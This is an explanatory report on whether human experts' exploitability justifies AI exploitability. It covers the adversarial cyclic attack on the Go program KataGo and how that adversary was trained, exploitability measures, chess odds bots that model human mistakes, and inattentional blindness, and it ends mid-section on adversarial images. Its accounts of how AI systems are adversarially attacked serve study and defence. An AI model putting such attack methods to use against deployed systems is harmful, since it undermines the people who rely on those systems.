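# Does human experts' exploitability make AI exploitability acceptable?

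## The argument from human fallibility

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Computers overtook the best human players in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and they have grown stronger since. In 2022 researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. This adversary won nearly every game against KataGo, although it plays so poorly that a novice can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo himself.

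A natural response is that human experts can be fooled too, so it is unremarkable when someone who knows a program's weak spot defeats it, and no reason to keep such programs out of serious work. This argument, which this report calls the human comparison, is partly right. How much of it is right depends on exactly what happened to KataGo and on what "exploitable" means.

### How KataGo lost

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, combines a neural network with a search. For each board position, the network outputs promising moves and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses both to simulate possible continuations before each move. Go programmers call these simulated moves "visits", and more visits generally mean stronger play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is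 already much stronger than the best humans.

KataGo reached that level by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary, a small network that started from random weights, against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose parameters stayed the same however often it lost. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network on any position, and its search used the outputs to predict KataGo's replies. A random network loses every game to a strong one and so has little to learn from, so the team started the adversary against early, weak versions from KataGo's training history. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and after the last version they raised the amount of search step by step, up to 131,072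 visits.

This procedure found two exploits. The first induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game under a computer scoring rule that favoured the adversary. Some Go players dismissed it as a technicality, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a hard-coded restriction on passing. The team then trained a new adversary against the patched program and found the cyclic attack, which does not depend on scoring rules.

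A player in Go captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the adversary steers the game so that KataGo builds a large group that forms a ring, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo does not defend in time because its network rates such groups as almost impossible to capture. Its estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then drops sharply, often a single move before the ring is captured.

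| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player, and in every other row of the table it is superhuman. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures are based on fifty games each, so their margin of error is about twelve points either way, but it is still fairly clear that more search makes the attack harder without stopping it.

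Training the adversary took 2,223 days of computing on a standard graphics processor of the time, at most 14% of the 15,881 or more that KataGo's own training took. A version of the adversary with about half that training already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attack still took a lot of computing, but the comparison with KataGo's training matters because anyone can beat a Go program by training a better one for longer, which would not reveal any weak spots.

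The adversary is not a better Go player than KataGo. *Human games*, a page of game records on the project's website, includes two games in which Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, though the adversary was at some disadvantage because its search modelled Wang as KataGo. The ranking is therefore circular, since a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices.

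Pelrine's games show that a person can learn the attack and carry it out unaided. He studied the adversary's game records beforehand but had no computer help during play. The research paper calls him a Go expert, while *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) calls him an amateur; both descriptions fit, since he is a strong player but not a professional. On the Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a custom version of KataGo. In the other game, his attack captured the ring as usual, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a top human player would beat practically anyone, and he beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move.

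Pelrine executed the attack unaided, but a machine had discovered it. KataGo had been public for three years, with professionals and enthusiasts using it constantly, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. The flaw has also proved difficult to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng (2025) found that some repairs stopped the known attacks but none held against newly trained adversaries. Other strong Go programs share the weakness to some degree.

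### What exploitability measures

Exploitability is how much an opponent who targets a player's or system's particular weaknesses can gain from it. Game theory makes this exact for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a value, $v^*$, which is the average payoff a player can guarantee by playing optimally, whatever the opponent does. Write $u(\sigma, \tau)$ for the average payoff of a player who uses strategy $\sigma$ against an opponent who uses $\tau$. The opponent's best response is the $\tau$ that makes this payoff as low as possible. Then

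$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = v^* - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

A strategy's exploitability is the game's value minus what the strategy earns against a best-responding opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) start from this difference in *Approximate Exploitability*. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the same quantity from the opponent's side, as the opponent's best payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff. The two are equal because each player's payoff is the negative of the other's.

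In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The value of the game is 0, since a player who picks each option with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent. A player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who always picks paper, so that strategy has an exploitability of 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible. If a player instead picks rock with probability 1/2 and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each, the best response is still paper, which wins half the time, loses a quarter of the time and otherwise draws. The opponent gains an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round, which is the strategy's exploitability.

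None of this depends on how well the strategies do against ordinary opponents. Suppose the other players at some club choose scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each.

| Strategy | Average payoff at the club | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always rock | +1/4 | 1 |
| Rock half the time, the others a quarter each | +1/16 | 1/4 |
| Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

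The club's league table reverses the exploitability ranking, so the most exploitable player is at the top. Always playing rock gets the best results against the current members, but it will lose to a newcomer who notices the pattern and plays paper.

This is the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. Average-case performance is the expected result over the opponents or inputs that a system ordinarily meets, and worst-case performance is the result against whichever opponent or input is worst for it. A system with a large gap between the two is brittle, meaning that it fails badly on some inputs despite performing well on typical ones. Ordinary matches can hide this gap even when the opponent is excellent. Timbers and colleagues pitted a nearly optimal strategy for Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, against a program that plays it badly. The strategy won only about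 30% of what a best response could have won, because it played soundly rather than trying to exploit its opponent's mistakes.

Nobody can compute KataGo's exploitability exactly, because Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions and finding the best response would mean working through them. An adversary's results give a lower bound, because the best response does at least as well as the adversary did. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the match is 1/2 by symmetry. KataGo at 4,096 visits won 2.7% of its games against the cyclic adversary, so its exploitability is at least about 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. At 10 million visits the bound falls to about 0.22. This may mean that KataGo is less exploitable with more visits, or only that this adversary was worse at exploiting it.

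Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, even though only the first can play chess well. This limitation of the measure bears directly on the comparison with humans. Timbers and colleagues propose also measuring how hard an exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training an adversary needs. KataGo does better on that scale than a program that always resigns. Similarly, in chess, their own method learned to beat an early version of a program trained in the style of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, but failed against later versions.

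### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the human comparison runs roughly like this:

1. Strong AI systems have weaknesses that an adversary can find and use to beat or mislead them.
2. Human experts have such weaknesses too.
3. People do not take the weaknesses of human experts as proof that the experts are incompetent.
4. People also go on relying on human experts in work where mistakes are costly.
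5. The weaknesses of AI systems resemble those of human experts in every respect that matters to these judgements.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 together imply that exploitability does not disprove that an AI system is really good at its task. If premise 4 replaces premise 3, they imply instead that exploitability is acceptable when people use the system. People tend to present the two conclusions together in conversation, so someone persuaded of the first may accept the second without realizing it.

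Premise 1 is well established for Go, and premise 2 is hard to deny in some form. The argument depends mainly on premise 5, and how much that premise must establish depends on the conclusion. For the conclusion about competence, humans and AIs need only be alike in that a player can be both skilled and exploitable. The human comparison is hardly needed to show this, since KataGo beats professionals and loses to the cyclic attack. For the conclusion about tolerance, the resemblance must extend to practical matters, such as how often an adversary can repeat the trick, how much harm each success does, and what happens afterwards.

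### Competence without tolerance

*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, disputes the conclusion about competence. It argues that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the source of the knowledge doesn't affect the match score. One reader found this framing misleading because people were carrying out a strategy that a KataGo-style training algorithm had used a lot of computation to find. The disagreement is mostly over the meaning of "superhuman". KataGo is superhuman if the word describes results against the opponents one normally meets, but at the settings Pelrine faced, it is not superhuman if the word means that no human can beat the program.

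A better objection concerns the kind of mistake. An experienced amateur who joined the discussion of Pelrine's games thought that no human player past the beginner stage would make it. Counting the empty points around a group is among the first things a Go player learns, and a competent player who saw the ring in danger would count. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the blunders as ones a human would avoid. KataGo is still a good Go player, but its mix of strengths and weaknesses differs from that of a human with similar results. When a professional plays brilliantly, spectators can safely infer that the professional also has the basics. That inference failed for KataGo, and people make it all the time when they decide what to trust an expert with.

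The conclusion about competence can be true even when the conclusion about tolerance is false. Suppose a club hires KataGo to play visitors for money. Visitors who play ordinary Go lose essentially every game, but one visitor in ten knows the cyclic attack and wins nine games out of ten with it, which is about Pelrine's rate. KataGo loses 9% of its games, and the club probably still makes a profit. If word then spreads until only visitors who know the attack come to play, KataGo loses 90% of its games. It is as skilled as before and would still beat every professional who has never heard of the attack, but the club can no longer afford to offer the games.

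The same program with the same flaw is acceptable as a study partner. Players use KataGo to review their own games, and none of them gains from making it fail. Whether the flaw is acceptable therefore depends on how the program is used, and in particular on whether that use attracts people who gain from failures. Gleave and colleagues draw a similar line. They think it unwise for now to deploy AI systems in any security-critical setting, and they give automated trading as an example of work in which bad actors have a reason to look for exploits. They also urge serious caution where safety is at stake but there is no attacker, since the conditions a system meets in use always differ somewhat from its training. That worry is reasonable, but the Go result supports it less directly, because large rings of stones hardly ever arise in normal play and it took an adversary to produce them reliably.

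### Would a professional fall for it twice?

In 2023, after the news of Pelrine's wins, people on LessWrong argued about much the same question as whether the club would do better with a human professional at the table. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who had posted the news there, commented that it was surprising that a person could learn such an attack on a Go program without colossal effort, though not that such attacks exist. Kosoy took this as some evidence, though not conclusive, that today's deep learning lacks something important that human intelligence has.

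Kosoy anticipated the comparison with humans and conceded that some bizarre sequence of moves might defeat a Go professional by bringing on something like a seizure, but found it hard to believe that a trick another human could learn fairly easily would work against professionals. Even if such a trick existed, Kosoy argued, a professional would probably not fall for it twice, whereas the only known way to protect a program was to have it play many games against the attacker, after which a different attack could be found. Another participant similarly argued that experts who lose to a strategy remember it or hear about it, while a program keeps losing until someone retrains it.

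The most insistent reply came from a participant who saw no reason why tricks against humans should be hard for humans to learn. Optical illusions exploit human perception and are easy to show to others. Stage magicians deceive audiences for a living, and con artists and abusers similarly exploit the judgement of particular people. The participant's main argument was that nobody has ever searched a human mind for weaknesses as systematically as the Go team searched KataGo. Another commenter added that people can keep falling for manipulation after it has hurt them repeatedly, as some do in abusive relationships.

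Kosoy was not persuaded, because people have always had plenty of reasons to look for such tricks against each other. Yet no magician wins at Go by playing odd moves, and no army has used stage magic as a weapon, with the possible exception of camouflage. Kosoy allowed that someone might eventually find a trick by playing a champion repeatedly and erasing the champion's memory after each game. Another participant had already imagined a similar experiment, in which a program uses a time machine to play one professional millions of times on the same day. This participant did not claim to know whether the program would find a mistaken idea about Go that the professional had never noticed.

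KataGo's history makes the argument from incentives weaker than it looks. Its users had three years to stumble on the cyclic attack and evidently did not. The flaw surfaced only after an adversary had played about a million games against copies of KataGo that never learned. A human professional playing two games a day would need nearly 1,400 years to play that many. The failure to find a simple trick against Go professionals is therefore poor evidence that none exists, although people have been studying each other for much longer than three years.

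Kosoy has the better case on repetition, at least for Go. Illusions and confidence tricks establish premise 2, that humans have weaknesses which other humans can learn to exploit. They do not show that an expert, beaten in their own field by a trick that takes an afternoon to learn, would lose the same way the next day. KataGo kept losing that way for as long as its parameters stayed fixed. The example of abusive relationships does show that people are not reliably quick to learn from being exploited, but affection, fear and dependence get in the way of learning there, and a professional reviewing a lost game has fewer such obstacles.

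So the dispute puts premise 5 in doubt but not premise 2. There are four replies to the human comparison, each based on a possible difference between human experts and AI systems. The reply from scale is that an adversary who has found one exploit can use it on an AI system repeatedly, and the reply from speed is that the attacks can come faster than anyone notices them. The reply from correlated failure is that many AI systems are copies of one another, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them at once. The reply from error correction is that human experts remember their defeats, warn their colleagues and work among people who check what they do, while an AI system may have much less of this protection.

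## How chess and Go experts are beaten through their weaknesses

Long before anyone trained an adversary against KataGo, chess players looked for weaknesses in chess programs by hand, and their approach became known as anti-computer chess. The programs of that time tried out moves and replies to a certain depth, then scored the resulting positions with a formula based on factors such as material and king safety. The score left out any threat that took effect beyond that depth. A human's best chance was therefore a closed position, where locked pawns leave few captures to calculate and a plan may take twenty moves to work.

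### Anti-computer chess

Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, exploited a weakness in the program X3D Fritz in November 2003. Playing White in the third game of their match, he closed the position on move 6, and by move 12 his pawns reached deep into Black's queenside. Black's only real hope was to attack by advancing the pawns on the other wing. Mueller (2003), annotating the game in *(1) Kasparov,G (2830)*, points out that Fritz never moved its f-pawn, which this plan required. Fritz moved its pieces about aimlessly while Kasparov won a pawn and slowly prepared to break through. The program's team resigned on move 45. According to the chess software company ChessBase, Fritz still evaluated White as only about a pawn and a half ahead at that point.

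Humans had coped with the same problem before. The Washington Times (2003) compared the game with one from the 1948 world championship tournament, in which Paul Keres, playing Black, had almost the same position. Keres immediately started a counterattack on the king's side and eventually won. The newspaper's columnist thought few human players of any strength would have failed as Fritz did. An amateur Go player later thought much the same about KataGo and its ring.

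Here, people are exploiting machines. This is more evidence for premise 1, that strong AI systems have weaknesses an adversary can use. It supports the human comparison only by analogy, because premise 2 requires cases in which the human expert loses.

### Surprises, trick plays and familiar moves

Chess professionals routinely prepare openings for a particular opponent. In the sixth game of the 2026 world championship match, Javokhir Sindarov tried to surprise Gukesh D with a risky opening, the Hyperaccelerated Dragon. According to *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026), a report on the free chess site Lichess, Sindarov gave up a rook for a less valuable piece on move 13, which put Gukesh's king and clock under pressure. Gukesh blundered on move 23 and lost two moves later.

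The team behind the chess program X3D Fritz prepared for Kasparov in a similar way in 2003. ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout* reports that the team was ready for his Berlin Defence and chose a line that kept the queens on the board, because humans then find it much harder to match a computer's calculations. Kasparov still got the closed position he wanted, but he blundered and lost.

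Go has trick plays (*hamete* in Japanese), which are unsound moves that do well if the opponent gives the natural-looking answer. If the opponent finds the refutation, the trickster ends up worse off than after an ordinary move. Trick plays are exploits because they work only against someone with a particular gap in their knowledge. Their victims are mostly amateurs, since strong players know the common ones or can work out the answer at the board. Opening surprises stop working in a similar way, because the victim can study the game that evening.

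The Einstellung effect (roughly "mental set" in German) is harder to overcome through study because it comes from experience. A familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps people from finding a better one. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested 17 expert players, most of them around master strength, and 17 novices from chess clubs. Each person chose White's best move in twelve positions, with up to three minutes for each. Eight positions were fillers to hide the purpose of the experiment. Each of the other four had what looked like a well-known checkmate, which one of Black's defenders prevented, and a better move elsewhere on the board.

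In one of the four positions, the familiar move was good but not the best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. In the other three positions, the familiar move was a blunder. The experts avoided it in all 51 attempts, and most of the novices avoided it too. Eye tracking showed that players who chose the good familiar move kept looking at its corner of the board, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere.

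Sheridan and Reingold built on experiments from 2008 by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet. In one, experts found a familiar five-move checkmate but missed an unfamiliar three-move one. They said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the first. Other experts found the shorter checkmate when the familiar one was absent. In another experiment, a familiar solution made players perform only as well as players three standard deviations weaker.

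An adversary could use this to make an expert miss the best move, but the expert would often still play a good one, and a checkmate in five moves wins the game even if there was one in three. The experts avoided the effect when the familiar move would have been a serious mistake. That finding rests on only three positions, but it differs greatly from KataGo's case, where the initial evaluation of the ring is disastrously wrong and usually remains wrong after a long search.

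### How the Leela bots learned to give odds

None of these cases involved a systematic search for human weaknesses like the one that found the cyclic attack on KataGo. The closest equivalent in chess is a family of bots built on Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program that combines a neural network with search, much as KataGo does. The bots give odds, meaning they start without a knight, a rook or even the queen. They played more than a million games on Lichess in about two years.

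*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) notes that before 2023 even the best chess programs could not consistently beat players rated above 2000, a good club level, when giving odds. This is because an ordinary search judges each move by the opponent's best reply. Suppose a program that is a rook down can choose between a quiet move, which gives it a 5% chance of winning, and a trap. The trap gives it a 60% chance if the opponent makes the natural reply and no chance if the opponent finds the refutation. A program using an ordinary search finds the refutation, values the trap at zero and plays the quiet move. If four humans in five would make the natural reply, the trap actually gives it a 0.8 × 60% = 48% chance of winning.

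The first remedy was a setting called contempt. The user enters the rating gap between the players, and the program adjusts its estimates of a win, draw or loss to match (Lc0, 2023). The setting accounted for how weak the opponent was, but not for which mistakes the opponent was likely to make. The network also had little experience of games in which it started with a piece missing. According to Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), when the network started without a bishop, it seemed to play as if the bishop were still there.

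The developers then began to tune networks specifically for odds. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, describes the first of these, which came from knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play. Larry Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and Kolby Mcgowan, another member of the project, give more detail on the procedure:

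1. The developers start from a strong existing Leela network, since starting from scratch would take millions of games.
2. They choose an opponent network that imitates people. One of the first was Maia, which learned from human games on Lichess. It predicts the exact human move up to 53% of the time, as Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, report, against about 43% for ordinary Leela.
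3. The two networks play between 100,000 and 500,000 games. Leela always has the missing piece, and the sides never switch.
4. The developers train the odds network on these games. Because the sides are fixed, it learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other, so its search can look for moves that humans are likely to answer badly.
5. Kaufman tests each new network, mainly against human-like opponents, and decides whether the bots should use it.

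In early 2025 the developers also changed the search. Joshi had noticed that the odds bots got worse if they searched for too long, because a longer search refutes its own traps. Joshi's method, search-contempt, searches normally until a position with the opponent to move has received a set number of visits, $N_{scl}$. From then on it chooses the opponent's reply $a$ with the fixed probability

$$P(a) = \frac{N_{scl}(a)}{N_{scl}}$$

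where $N_{scl}(a)$ is how many of those first visits went to reply $a$. If the limit is five and four of the visits went to the natural reply, the search goes on expecting that reply four times in five, however badly it turns out. The program can think much longer about its own moves while its picture of the opponent stays fallible. Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

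| Positions searched per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, search-contempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Search-contempt raised the bots' rating against people online by about 150 points on chess's Elo scale, the difference between scoring 50% and 70% against the same opponents. Mcgowan reports that even the improved search eventually finds the replies that defeat its own tricks, and suggests borrowing an idea from the search that the adversary used against KataGo.

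This is why the bots prefer complicated positions to the objectively best moves. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on Lichess, shows Leela avoiding a trade by retreating a knight to a worse square, which an equally strong opponent would probably punish. Leela also heads for strange pawn structures that few humans have played. The post compares this to playing paper against someone who favours rock. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler similarly finds that in odds chess, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the side giving odds often has to sacrifice even more material to get winning chances.

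It seems likely that the odds bots owe their results to both sound technique and their model of human play. When a member of the computer chess forum TalkChess suggested that the bots' style would probably work less well against other engines, Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, replied that the side with less material should avoid even trades against anyone, since it is better to be down nine to eight than five to four. But in Kaufman's tests, the odds bots did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games, and probably better by a smaller margin against traditional engines.

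Kaufman also found little difference between giving odds to a human rated 2500 and to a human-like program of the same strength, which suggests that an attack developed against the program transfers well to humans. This is relevant to the LessWrong thought experiment about a program that replays the same professional millions of times. Leela's developers couldn't replay a real professional, but they could have Leela play an imitation of strong humans hundreds of thousands of times, and what it learned worked on real ones. The imitation was of strong players in general, so a bot trained on one person's games might do better still against that person.

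### The bots against masters

How well grandmasters do against the bots depends heavily on how much time they have. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a TalkChess discussion from January 2025, reports that nobody had beaten the Leela bot at knight odds and bullet speed (a minute or two per player for the whole game) in nearly a thousand games, hundreds of them against grandmasters. Benjamin, a three-time US champion then aged 60, went on to win a match against the same bot with hours to think, though Kaufman (2025) called the match close.

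| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Result for Leela |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical (hours) | Lost narrowly |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Field in Jerusalem | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
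| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

The Jerusalem match of November 29, 2025 is the best test of rook odds with plenty of time to think. Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the players met at a chess club, which ruled out cheating, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. Those who received a rook were rated 1900 to 2463, with an average of 2166. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer.

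Leela scored 18 + 8/2 = 22 points from 31 games, or 71%. In the Elo system, a player who scores a fraction $p$ has performed above the opponents' average rating by

$$D = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 22/31$ this gives about 155 points, and 2166 + 155 = 2321. That is above the 2300 needed for the title of FIDE Master, two steps below grandmaster. With only 31 games, any rating from about 2220 to 2460 would be consistent with the score. Many of the players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings, so 2321 is probably too low.

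Leela kept positions so complicated that its human opponents eventually ran short of time or overlooked something a master can usually see given enough time. Its wins rarely came from obvious blunders. The players who beat it simplified into winning endgames, and all scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy. Some players scored 90 to 92% and still lost.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat another of the bots over 30 consecutive blitz games. This bot starts without its queen, and its opponent starts without a knight. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then added a second per move to the time limit, but several grandmasters still failed. Xiong, whose international blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize with a score of 20 to 14, although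 he lost more games than he won on his first day. The next best score at that time limit was 25 to 32, by the International Master Felix Xie.

In many of these games Leela aimed for closed positions, in which its grandmaster opponents, playing against the clock, could not see how to make progress without giving back some of their extra material. Kasparov had used closed positions against Fritz 22 years earlier for much the same reason, since programs could not find a plan in them.

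### Ordinary mistakes or a blind spot?

The Jerusalem players did very badly by the measure of exploitability used for KataGo. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a perfect player with an extra rook should score 1, since nobody doubts that a rook is enough to win. The humans scored 9 points from 31 games, or 0.29, which is about 0.71 short and directly supports premise 2. But the measure counts everything a best-responding opponent can gain, whether by targeting a particular weakness or just by playing better chess. KataGo's adversary loses to novices, so nearly all of its success comes from targeting. Leela is superhuman even without giving odds, so its success may come partly from playing better chess.

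Still, strength alone does not explain Leela's results. Komodo Dragon, another superhuman engine, had 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, the time limit at which the tuned Leela beat Lenderman 15–3. Komodo scored 33% and Leela 83%, which is a big gap, though the comparison is rough because the opponents were different. This gap and the 150 points from search-contempt suggest that a model of how humans err helps a very strong program a lot. It would probably help a weak player much less, because a weak player could set the same problems but not take advantage of the errors. Pelrine could use the cyclic attack unaided, but it is hard to imagine an amateur studying Leela's games and then beating grandmasters without a rook.

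In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz results prove nothing, because anyone can make silly mistakes at that speed. Kaufman replied that titled players will rarely play long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He conceded that the bots' ratings would fall by several hundred points with more time. He thought people lost partly because the bots outplayed them and partly through tactical blunders, though at full queen odds there was usually a fairly obvious blunder. Another participant pointed out that the bots start from lost positions, so they can't win or even draw unless the human makes a mistake.

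The figures for rook odds partly support Whittington. Leela performed at 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, and at 2321 in classical games in Jerusalem, nearly 600 points lower. By Lc0's estimate, the usual gap between blitz and classical play is about 500 points, so most of the human players' improvement is the general effect of having more time. In a 60-move game, each player has about 5 minutes at the blitz limit and 120 at the classical one.

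KataGo gained much less from extra search. Searching about 2,400 times as much cut the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72%, which is a fall of roughly 460 points by the Elo formula. The comparison is crude because it covers two different games and two different groups of human players. Still, it fits the idea that people mostly made mistakes they could have caught, while KataGo's search kept starting from a wrong evaluation.

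Practice can be slow to protect people, however. A participant in the Benjamin discussion counted that one International Master had lost 169 of his last 177 games against the knight-odds bot, most of them blitz, and won only two. A professional may not fall for the same trick twice, but Leela can keep creating new complications until one works.

Experts mostly show ordinary fallibility under pressure, which Leela is unusually good at turning into wins. The closest thing to a shared blind spot is probably a reluctance to give back material to simplify the game, and even that looks possible to correct. One forum member, who had won only about a fifth of some 1,400 games, wrote that he had learned to give material back from playing the bot, and that he now fell for far fewer of its stalemate tricks.

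## Confidence tricks and blind spots outside games

A chess player can see every piece and knows that the opponent is setting traps. In most other expert work, people such as doctors, fingerprint analysts and office staff usually assume that nobody is trying to fool them, so an adversary can exploit what they fail to notice, what they misperceive and whom they trust. Premise 2 of the human comparison, that experts have exploitable weaknesses, can therefore be tested outside board games.

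### Missing what is in plain view

Radiologists search for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, by scrolling through a stack of CT images. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, gave 24 radiologists five sets of scans to search and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last set. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the 24 (83%) did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

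People can miss a fully visible object because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. The task largely determines what they notice. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) describes experiments in which people track black shapes on a screen and ignore white ones. They are more likely to notice an unexpected dark grey shape than a light grey one, and the pattern reverses if they track the white shapes. Lung nodules look light on a scan, so a radiologist searching for them is probably less likely to notice something large and dark.

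People miss more when they are busy. In one experiment that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation in which someone had left a swab at the edge of the picture. Sixteen of the 34 who only watched noticed the swab, compared with 3 of the 39 who had to count the movements of two instruments.

Magicians produce the same kind of blindness on purpose. To make a coin vanish, a magician pretends to pass it from the right hand to the left, then looks at the closed left hand. Spectators tend to look where the magician looks, so they watch the empty hand while the right hand casually carries the coin towards a pocket. A joke or a question at that moment distracts them further. The gorilla experiment suggests that the trick can work even on a spectator who glances at the hand holding the coin.

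Magicians traditionally avoid repeating a trick for the same audience, because people who know what is coming watch for it. Similarly, researchers get only one true test of inattentional blindness per person, because anyone they have asked about a gorilla will start looking for gorillas. Knowing what to look for can help experts a lot. Garg and colleagues, whom Hults and colleagues cite, used MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists missed lesions in 21 patients in routine readings, while two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion failed to find any in an average of 4.5 patients.

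It is less clear whether expertise helps people notice what they are not looking for. Robson and Tangen (*The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, 2023) asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. The last pair contained either a small gorilla near the edge of a print or a large one blended into the ridges across most of it. Simons and Schlosser (*Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, 2017) had police trainees and experienced officers approach a car with a gun on the dashboard. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, 2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants.

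| Task | Unexpected object | Experts who missed it | Novices or trainees who missed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching lung scans | Gorilla | 83% | 100% |
| Matching fingerprints | Small gorilla | 70% | 80% |
| Matching fingerprints | Large gorilla | 90% | 55% |
| Traffic stop | Gun | 33% | 58% |
| 14 studies combined | Various | 56% | 62% |

The combined difference of six points could easily be due to chance. The exception is the large gorilla, which the analysts missed more often than the novices did, although they spent about twice as long on the prints and matched them far more accurately (93% against 69%). Robson and Tangen think analysts learn to ignore differences in pressure and ink, and the gorilla looked like such a difference. If so, the blind spot comes from their expertise, much as a familiar checkmate can keep a chess master from finding a better one. But the groups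 were small, and the difference is no longer significant if noticing the gorilla means mentioning it before the researchers asked.

Missing a gorilla does a patient no harm, and the radiologists were still much better than novices at finding nodules. More seriously, 33 of 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules in another experiment failed to report a large breast mass on the same scan. But nobody gains from that mistake. To exploit such a blind spot, an adversary must control what the expert sees and profit from what the expert misses, as a driver with a gun might. Experience also seems to have helped most in the driver example.

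### Images that shift human judgement

Adding a carefully computed faint pattern to a photograph of a cat can make an image-classifying neural network label it a dog, while people still see a cat. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. A pattern computed for some networks often fools others too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such patterns also fool people.

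The team added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred the picture roughly as the human eye does, then computed patterns that fooled all ten at once. The patterns changed pixel values by up to 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, enough for people to see. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then chose between two categories such as cat and dog. For comparison, they also saw pictures with the pattern flipped upside down, which is just as noisy but hardly affects the networks.

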